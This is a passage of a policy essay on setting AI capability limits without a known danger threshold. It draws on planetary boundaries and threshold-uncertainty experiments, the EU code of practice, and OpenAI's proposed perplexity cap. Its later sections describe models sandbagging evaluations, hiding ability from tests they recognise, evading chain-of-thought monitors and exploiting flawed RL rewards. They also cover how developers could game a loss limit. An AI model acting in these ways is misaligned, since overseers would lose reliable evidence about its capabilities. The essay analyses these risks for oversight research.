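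Evidence that raised the lower end of the range would do the most to change this. If a developer had good grounds to rule out danger below 10 times the present level, a 4x step would carry no risk on this calculation, however uncertain the upper end remained. Nobody has produced such grounds for AI research, and METR and Anthropic disagree about whether AI has passed the warning level.

### Limits without a known threshold

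A company can still set a limit well below any level of capability at which it considers danger plausible, much as environmental scientists have done for thresholds they cannot locate. When a model reaches the limit, the company's managers must decide what to do, which they might otherwise put off indefinitely. The limit can serve this purpose without being accurate, as long as it is clear and low enough to be reached while there is still time to act.

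The problem with a low threshold is that a model will probably cross it while still appearing harmless. Mowshowitz expects any leading laboratory in that position to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their rules miss, which is somewhat reassuring but does not depend on having a threshold.

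A company is more likely to keep a limit if reaching it triggers an outside review rather than a pause, because a review costs far less and gives managers less reason to argue that the limit was wrong. Anthropic says that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter requirements. It could have one of those trigger the review automatically, such as a score of 60 percent on CoBench, which Model 2 has already passed.

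A more cautious developer could stay within the range that experience has shown to be safe, as Los Alamos did when it ended each gate where its convincing evidence ended. It would need to know only that its present models have not caused the danger, not where the danger begins. This works for a warhead because the design can stay the same for decades. A company that uses its models for research can't stay within the safe range just by freezing their capabilities, because the models keep finding better algorithms and ways to use them, and the company's rate of progress might still double. It would also have to limit how much research the models do, and rivals could overtake it if they did not adopt the same limits.

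Experience is also weaker evidence here than it was for the warheads. Months of use without a disaster show that the danger threshold was not crossed in an obvious way, but they are weak evidence against harm that takes longer to appear, such as a flaw that one model has passed on to its successors.

The remaining option is to take smaller steps, which limit how far a developer can overshoot the threshold. A developer that moves 4x at a time may end up almost 4x past the threshold, while one that moves 1.2x at a time will be at most 1.2x past it. If harm appears gradually, the second developer can see the first signs and retreat. Smaller steps do not reduce the chance of eventually crossing the threshold, because two 2x steps produce the same total increase as one 4x step.

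If harm rises sharply at some capability level, even a 1.2x step may be too much. If it rises gradually, small steps help only if people notice the harm before the next step. At the rate METR currently measures, time horizons grow 1.2x in about four weeks, so if signs of harm take three months to appear, a developer will have taken three more steps by then. To benefit from small steps, the developer would have to wait three months after each one, which would limit growth to about 2x a year instead of 10x.

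## Planetary boundaries and thresholds nobody can locate

Environmental scientists also worry about thresholds they cannot locate, but some have set numerical limits anyway. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) lists nine processes that help keep the Earth in the fairly stable state of the past 10,000 years, when farming and complex societies developed. They include the climate, the ozone layer, the nitrogen cycle and the loss of species. The paper proposes limits, called planetary boundaries, for seven of the nine.

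### A limit at the safe end of a zone

For each process, Rockström and colleagues chose something measurable, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. They then estimated the range in which a dangerous threshold might lie, the "zone of uncertainty", and put the boundary at the safe end of that zone. If the threshold does lie in the zone, staying within the boundary avoids it, even though its exact location is unknown.

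Rockström and colleagues say that the position of a boundary depends on how much risk people are willing to take, how long they might exceed the boundary, and how well the affected societies could cope. The evidence therefore doesn't determine the position, and another group could accept the same zone of uncertainty and put the boundary in the middle of it.

Setting a boundary takes judgement even where scientists know the threshold. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, which reduces the dissolved carbonate that corals and molluscs need. On the scale scientists use, some shells start to dissolve below a value of 1, and the average before industrialisation was 3.44. But many organisms suffer well above 1, so Rockström and colleagues put the boundary at 80 percent of the pre-industrial average, or about 2.75, which they called subjective.

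### Carbon dioxide

The climate boundary is meant mainly to prevent the loss of the large polar ice sheets. Geological evidence suggests the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues therefore set the zone at 350 to 550 ppm and the boundary at 350. The figure of 350 came from the climate scientist James Hansen, a co-author, as *350. Remember that number for the rest of your life* recounts.

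The evidence comes from ice sheets that formed as carbon dioxide fell, and they may not melt at the same concentration at which they formed. An existing ice sheet can survive in a climate too warm for a new one to form, which would put the threshold higher. On the other hand, climate models then left out slow changes such as shrinking ice and shifting vegetation. With those included, doubling carbon dioxide might eventually warm the planet by about 6°C instead of 3°C.

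In the weapons laboratories' terms, the margin at the boundary is 450 − 350 = 100 ppm and the uncertainty is also 100 ppm, so the confidence ratio is 1. The boundary therefore covers the estimated zone but leaves no extra margin in case the zone is wrong. With the same uncertainty, the laboratories' ratio of 3 would require a boundary of 150 ppm, far below the roughly 280 ppm in the air before industrialisation.

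Carbon dioxide had already reached 387 ppm when Rockström and colleagues proposed the limit. By the 2025 assessment it had risen to 423 ppm, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*, and the upper end of the zone had come down to 450 ppm.

| Carbon dioxide | M/U with a zone of 350–550 ppm | M/U with a zone of 350–450 ppm |
|---|---|---|
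| 350 ppm, the boundary | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 387 ppm, in 2009 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 423 ppm, in the 2025 assessment | 0.27 | −0.46 |

These ratios treat the middle of each zone as the best estimate of the threshold. Atmospheric CO2 is 27 ppm below the middle of the original zone but 23 ppm above the middle of the revised one. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries Over Time*, a chart of the successive assessments, warns that changes in the science can move a reading even if the planet has not changed.

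How close the climate appears to be to danger also depends on the scale used. Rockström and colleagues gave climate change a second boundary, based on how much extra energy human activity traps near the Earth's surface. They set it at 1 watt per square metre, with a zone up to 1.5, and estimated the level at the time at 1.6, with a wide margin of error. So in 2009 the climate was near the safe end of the first boundary's zone and past the dangerous end of the second's. In the 2026 assessment, the trapped heat is deep in the high-risk zone, according to Globaïa's *7 of 9 Planetary Boundaries are breached* (2026).

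### Life beyond the boundary

The Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that people have now crossed seven of the nine boundaries. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that ocean heat reached a record in 2025. Between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84 percent of the world's coral reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching. The scientists also worry that heat, drought and fire are reducing how much carbon dioxide plants and soils absorb.

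These are serious harms, but they don't show where the ice-sheet threshold lies. Hotter water would have damaged the coral even if scientists had put the boundary at 400 ppm. The survival of the ice sheets doesn't show that 350 was too strict either, because large ice sheets melt slowly and the boundary is at the safe end of the zone. The Irish Times' *First planetary health check issues Earth red alert* (2024), covering the Potsdam Institute's first yearly assessment, reported that crossing a boundary means entering an area of rising risk, without drastic change overnight. We would therefore expect the ice sheets to still be in place after years above 350 ppm whether the limit was well chosen or much too cautious.

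Rockström and colleagues also set each boundary on the assumption that people had not crossed any of the others, though they estimated in the same paper that people had already crossed three. People have now crossed seven, so a limit that was safe by itself may be too loose. Damage to forests, for example, can leave more carbon dioxide in the air.

### Paying to avoid an uncertain catastrophe

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether people will pay to avoid a catastrophe when they don't know where it begins. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that it was about climate change.

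Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to a joint project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but the pledges weren't binding.

Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. They contributed 150.9 chips on average, and eight of them avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than promised. Ten other groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. They contributed 77.2 on average, and all suffered the loss. Only one of these groups gave enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and its chance was 7 percent.

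Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have the same effect. When players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. The last ten groups knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss, and all of them failed to avoid it.

Players who did not know the threshold pledged an average of 15.8 chips each, compared with 14.7 among players who knew both the threshold and the loss. But they contributed an average of only 7.7, less than the players who knew both.

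In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tried to find how wide the uncertainty must be before cooperation fails. They ran the game with 300 more students and three narrower ranges, and compared the results with their earlier ones.

| Threshold, in chips | Average contribution of a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Reduction in a player's expected loss from one more chip |
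|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | €15, if it is the 150th |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | €1.50 |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | None | €0.75 |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | None | €0.50 |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | None | €0.15 |

Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. With a range of 145–155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of doing so. With a range of 140–160, no group reached even 140, though one reached 139.

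The last column shows why. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, so the net cost is €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide and the group is within it, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. That saves the buyer a tenth of €15, or €1.50, so the chip is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips wide, the saving is only €0.75, and a selfish player does better keeping the euro, even if everyone else contributes a full share. The group would still gain from the chip, because all ten players would save €0.75 each. But when every player reasons this way, nobody buys the expensive chips and the catastrophe is certain.

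The theory puts the dividing line at

widest range that supports cooperation = loss / net cost of a chip = 15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips

If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would move to 158 chips, and players should be able to cooperate even with a threshold between 100 and 200. The experiments therefore do not show that a zone as wide as 350 to 550 ppm must defeat cooperation between countries, because the outcome also depends on how much each country would lose in a catastrophe and how much it would pay to help prevent one. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest, as a rough interpretation, that countries might recognise 350 ppm as the best limit and still end up above 550, but they leave the real-world estimates to further research.

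Countries also negotiate repeatedly, whereas these students played for money only once. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, then learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132. This warning increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, did not. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, so it is still worth warning people about a danger that nobody can locate.

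### Boundaries with no known threshold

Some planetary boundaries are not based on any known global threshold. In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) criticised Rockström and colleagues' limit of 10 extinctions per million species per year, finding no evidence that ecosystems fail above this rate or any other. For example, after Polynesians reached Hawaii about 1,500 years ago, they wiped out so many species that even the global extinction rate for the decade would have been exceptional. Montoya and colleagues asked why such losses should cause a worldwide collapse that is only now visible.

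They also saw a moral hazard. People may take a limit to mean that "growth within limits" is acceptable, and conclude that they can keep depleting the planet as long as it is not obviously collapsing. A focus on tipping points can also lead to bad policy. To keep European forests from reaching a tipping point in timber production, advisers recommended thinning them and planting hardier trees, which endangered old-growth forests and the species that depend on them.

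*A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017), by the framework's main authors, had already answered the online version of this article. They wrote that a boundary is not a tipping point and that they assume most of the nine processes, including species loss, have no single global threshold. Even where they think a threshold exists, they do not put the boundary at it. They are right that their critics had confused the two, since the 2009 paper already separated boundaries with a known global threshold from those without one.

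But this defence makes the number itself harder to justify. The carbon dioxide zone describes uncertainty about where a particular event would happen. The extinction zone, from 10 to 100, contains no known global event, so it is unclear what evidence could show that 10 is a better limit than 5 or 20. *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, a rejoinder by Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, quotes the defenders' comparison of a boundary to a fence near a cliff. The comparison fits the carbon dioxide limit but not the extinction limit, which has no known global threshold behind it.

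The rejoinder also objects that the measures keep changing and lack clear units. A 2015 revision had widened the species boundary to cover both genetic diversity and the functions of living things in ecosystems. *A doubly frustrating exchange* (Rockström, Richardson and Steffen, 2018) replies that the revision defined both terms carefully. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman have since called the successive versions "ever-changing" and misleading.

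The defenders answer the charge of moral hazard by pointing out that extinctions are running at 10 to 100 times the boundary, so returning to it would require a major transformation rather than let people carry on as they are. They add that the same objection would apply to targets their critics praise, such as protecting 17 percent of the world's land. The second reply is persuasive, but the first works only for a boundary that people have already crossed. In 2009 the oceans were still within the acidification boundary, at 2.9 against a minimum of about 2.75, and by 2025 they had passed it. The boundary did not prevent this, though nothing suggests that it encouraged anyone to emit more carbon dioxide.

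Barrett and Dannenberg's results give the critics some support. When both the threshold and the loss were certain, 83 percent of players proposed exactly 150 chips, just enough to avoid the threshold, and their groups contributed on average less than one chip above that. Doing the minimum is sensible if the threshold is exact. If people treat a planetary boundary the same way, they will use all the room below it, so the boundary has to include whatever margin they need.

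### Why parties respect a limit

Countries have returned to the safe side of one boundary, the limit on ozone loss. The ozone layer has no clear threshold outside the polar regions, and Rockström and colleagues put the limit at a 5 percent loss. The defenders say the world crossed it in the late 1980s and came back by phasing out the responsible chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If a country would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain by leaving the phase-out to others, it has a reason to join even if nobody knows where the danger begins.

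Scientists can therefore set a useful limit without locating a threshold, but where they set it depends on how much risk they will tolerate. A government can accept all their evidence and still prefer a higher limit. An AI company that doesn't know where automated research becomes dangerous can do the same. Each also has less reason to respect the limit than if the threshold were known, because it bears the full burden of its own restraint but lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly.

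## Margins as rules: the European code of practice and the limits proposed in late 2026

The European Union can use access to its market to enforce rules, as the members of the Montreal Protocol do, because most AI developers want to sell there. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must include a safety margin when it judges whether a model's risks are acceptable, but the code does not specify the margin's size. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more quantitative rule that would limit how well a developer's models may predict text.

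### What the European code requires

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to do that. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

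In Commitment 4, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories promise to specify what risk they will accept and to decide on that basis "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using a model. They specify this with risk tiers, which, as CSET explains, must be measurable and based on what a model can do. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that it can't raise its tolerance when a release is due. Google DeepMind's rule that staff may move an alert threshold after a model crosses it fits poorly with that aim. But an alert is only a warning, and the company could move it while keeping its limits on acceptable risk fixed.

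The margin comes in when a company compares a model with its tiers. Under the code, the margin has to suit the risk in question and allow for several kinds of error and change:

- The model may improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers did not elicit the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have proved inaccurate before.
- Safeguards may fail, or people may get round them.

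The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says companies "quantify the safety margin" in this step, but the code gives no figure or formula.

Suppose a company's tier begins at 60 percent on some test and its model scores 50, so the margin is 10 points. Better elicitation might add 8 points and improvements before the next assessment another 6. Together they could add 14, which is more than the margin. Root-sum-square would give an uncertainty of 10 and a confidence ratio of 1, but it is the wrong method here because both effects raise the score and developers expect their models to improve. The test score also doesn't capture failed safeguards, because if users find a way round a safeguard, the score stays at 50 while the harm the model can do rises.

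The code's list also does not name uncertainty about where danger begins, which was the uncertainty that mattered most in the earlier AI examples. A company could and should count this as a possible error in its assessment. But it could also treat its own tier as exact and still claim to have covered every item on the list.

Signatories must also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. This may be the more useful duty, because a forecast with dates can prove wrong in public. If a company expected to reach a tier in 2028 and reached it in 2026, the Commission would have good grounds to ask for a wider margin next time.

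None of the three signatories' main safety policies specifies the size of the margin. Google DeepMind does not quantify its "safety margin" or "safety buffer", and Anthropic had dropped its 6x buffer by the time it signed. OpenAI avoids the need for a margin in cybersecurity by assuming that each new model could reach High. The Commission can therefore check that a company has considered a margin much more easily than it can show that the margin is too small. To show that, it would have to argue that the margin was inappropriate for a tier the company had defined itself.

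### Limits well short of expert level

In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made recommendations that would help set the size of a margin. They wanted developers to set limits well below the ability of human experts, and to test further whenever the confidence interval around a model's score overlaps the limit.

Suppose experts score 80 percent on a set of questions and a developer sets its limit at 50 percent. A model answers 44 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 54 percent, which includes the limit, so the developer has to test again. If the model then scores 44 percent on 400 questions, the interval narrows to between 39 and 49 percent, which is entirely below the limit, and the developer can go ahead.

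An outsider could check this rule, and it makes the developer produce evidence before proceeding, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in the answers, so the 30 points between the limit and expert level must allow for weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance. Expert level is a reasonable place to measure from, since people know roughly what experts can do. A model might still be dangerous below that level, by patiently helping a novice at every step, or harmless above it, if the test leaves out something an attacker needs.

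### Perplexity

Under the European code, each company chooses its own scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed for comparing models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

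A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose that a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/8) / 3 = 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it had given all three tokens a probability of 1/2, the log-perplexity would have been 0.69 and the perplexity 2. Lower values mean better prediction, so a limit on ability is set as a minimum value. Log-perplexity is the same as the cross-entropy loss that Anthropic once planned to use to estimate effective compute. Developers call it pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the main stage of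 training on text.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. An unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), that developers commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

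Such a limit would soon matter. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward. The unreleased model is 0.032 above the top of Pachocki's range. OpenAI would close that gap in two and a half months at the newer rate, or in about a year and a half at the older one. The newer rate comes from only a few models. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI concedes its sample of code is small.

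A confidence ratio can't be calculated reliably here, because nobody has measured Pachocki's range. He says that he does not know what the new capabilities will be, and nobody has shown that danger begins at 0.69 rather than at 0.72 or 0.60. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. If the threshold is 0.69, give or take 0.01, the margin is 0.042 and M/U is 4.2, well above the weapons laboratories' 3. An uncertainty of 0.05 in the threshold, which seems modest given the lack of successful predictions, would bring the ratio below 1.

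### The same loss with different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The most basic is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

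Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The figures below appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so their losses can't be compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
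|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A floor of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and stopped GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher. o3 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. That gain is about three times the gap between Fable 5.2 and the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and barely improved on GPT-4's pretraining, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training.

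In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This is a serious objection to basing a limit on loss alone, because a limit has to guarantee that a model's capabilities don't exceed a certain level, which requires an upper bound.

A cap on loss might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those built on base models of equal perplexity, the capability index rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies, a margin that now lasts six months would last almost a year under a cap, with a range of 8 to 17 months. Ivanov is unsure that the result would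 apply to them, especially once a cap made later training the main way to improve a model. Developers would then presumably put more effort into later training, which would reduce the time gained.

Loss is nevertheless a better guide to ability than training compute, which several laws use. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law can predict accuracy on common tests directly from the training budget, without estimating loss first. But their power law holds for a fixed ratio of training text to model size, and better training methods would change it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold California and New York use to define frontier models. Anthropic has been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered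 to 10²⁵. Even that would need regular revision, because Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single training run.

### Making a good model look worse

Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit that sets a minimum, a developer close to it would benefit from a higher loss. Kaplan describes several ways to raise the loss without weakening the finished model. The developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on something other than predicting the next token, or leave the test text in a format the model has seldom seen. Customers never see the loss, so a high figure does the company almost no harm. A low score on a capability index does more harm, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about the score, and an auditor might catch the lie.

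*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They admit that even an expert might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

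Companies can also get different figures honestly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 9 for both. The log-perplexity is 0.9 if the sentence is divided into 10 tokens, but 0.6 if it is divided into 15. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test text, so honest differences look like a much smaller problem than deliberate ones.

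### More reinforcement learning

A limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models. Kaplan considers a shift toward reinforcement learning the more dangerous direction. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which reward a model for succeeding at a task. If an environment's rewards are flawed, heavy training can teach the model to exploit the flaw, and some recent misbehaviour appears to have begun this way.

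As evidence, Kaplan published results for four recent models from an automated audit in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test. The results also support only half of his argument, because they compare models that differ in the strength of their pretraining. Testing his warning would mean starting from one base model, varying the amount of reinforcement learning and measuring the effect on behaviour.

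*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence on the other side. Its results show that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning will see less of what a model is doing. Kaplan accepts that this happens, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. He replies that better pretraining also produces better monitoring models, but this is reassuring only if the monitors improve at least as fast as the models they watch.

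### Is perplexity a good variable?

The weapons laboratories wanted a variable that they could measure and that was close to the cause of failure. Perplexity is easy to measure, at least within one company. It is a single number that developers can track during training, so a company could stop a run at the limit instead of discovering weeks later that it had passed it. The margin would then not have to cover capability growth between tests.

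The scale itself is less satisfactory. Log-perplexity has an unknown lowest possible value, because some of any text is impossible to predict. Larsen and colleagues list this "unknown floor" among four difficulties that Pachocki raised himself. As models approach the floor, each further reduction of 0.01 may represent more progress than the last, so a margin of 0.04 might give less protection at 0.70 than at 0.90.

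Perplexity is also only distantly related to the cause of most failures. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities. In this respect perplexity resembles the load on a part, which Raboin thought a worse variable than the stress inside it. Perplexity is even less closely connected to the risk of a biological attack.

The limit is much closer to the point where chain-of-thought monitoring breaks down, if draganover's correlation holds for future models. Pachocki's milestone addresses the same failure, because a successor to such monitoring would let developers pass the limit. A company could measure how much its models can do without written reasoning at each level of loss, and set the floor where its monitors begin to miss things. This rule would be narrower than a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, but the company could find the threshold by experiment.

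Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but also track a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants monitoring and AI's share of development work to get at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Tests of evasion are the closest of these measures to the cause of a misalignment disaster, although a model that recognises the tests could hide its ability. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to that of staff, so that they can test unreleased models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. These evaluators could check for the ways of gaming loss that Kaplan describes, which makes his objection about gaming somewhat less serious.

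Larsen and colleagues would accept even a simple cap on perplexity if a reasonable third party administered it. They agree that such a cap is incomplete, and think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. But they expect a cap to gain some time, and think companies could add to an imperfect standard later.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about the progress that accumulates while a cap is in force. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies could not yet use, and a company that broke the agreement, or waited for it to end, could apply them all at once. At the 2026 rate, six months of unused progress would lower log-perplexity by 0.078. A single new model could then go from 0.732 to 0.654, passing through Pachocki's entire range without anyone having tested a model inside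 it. To prevent this, they would also restrict research on better pretraining methods.
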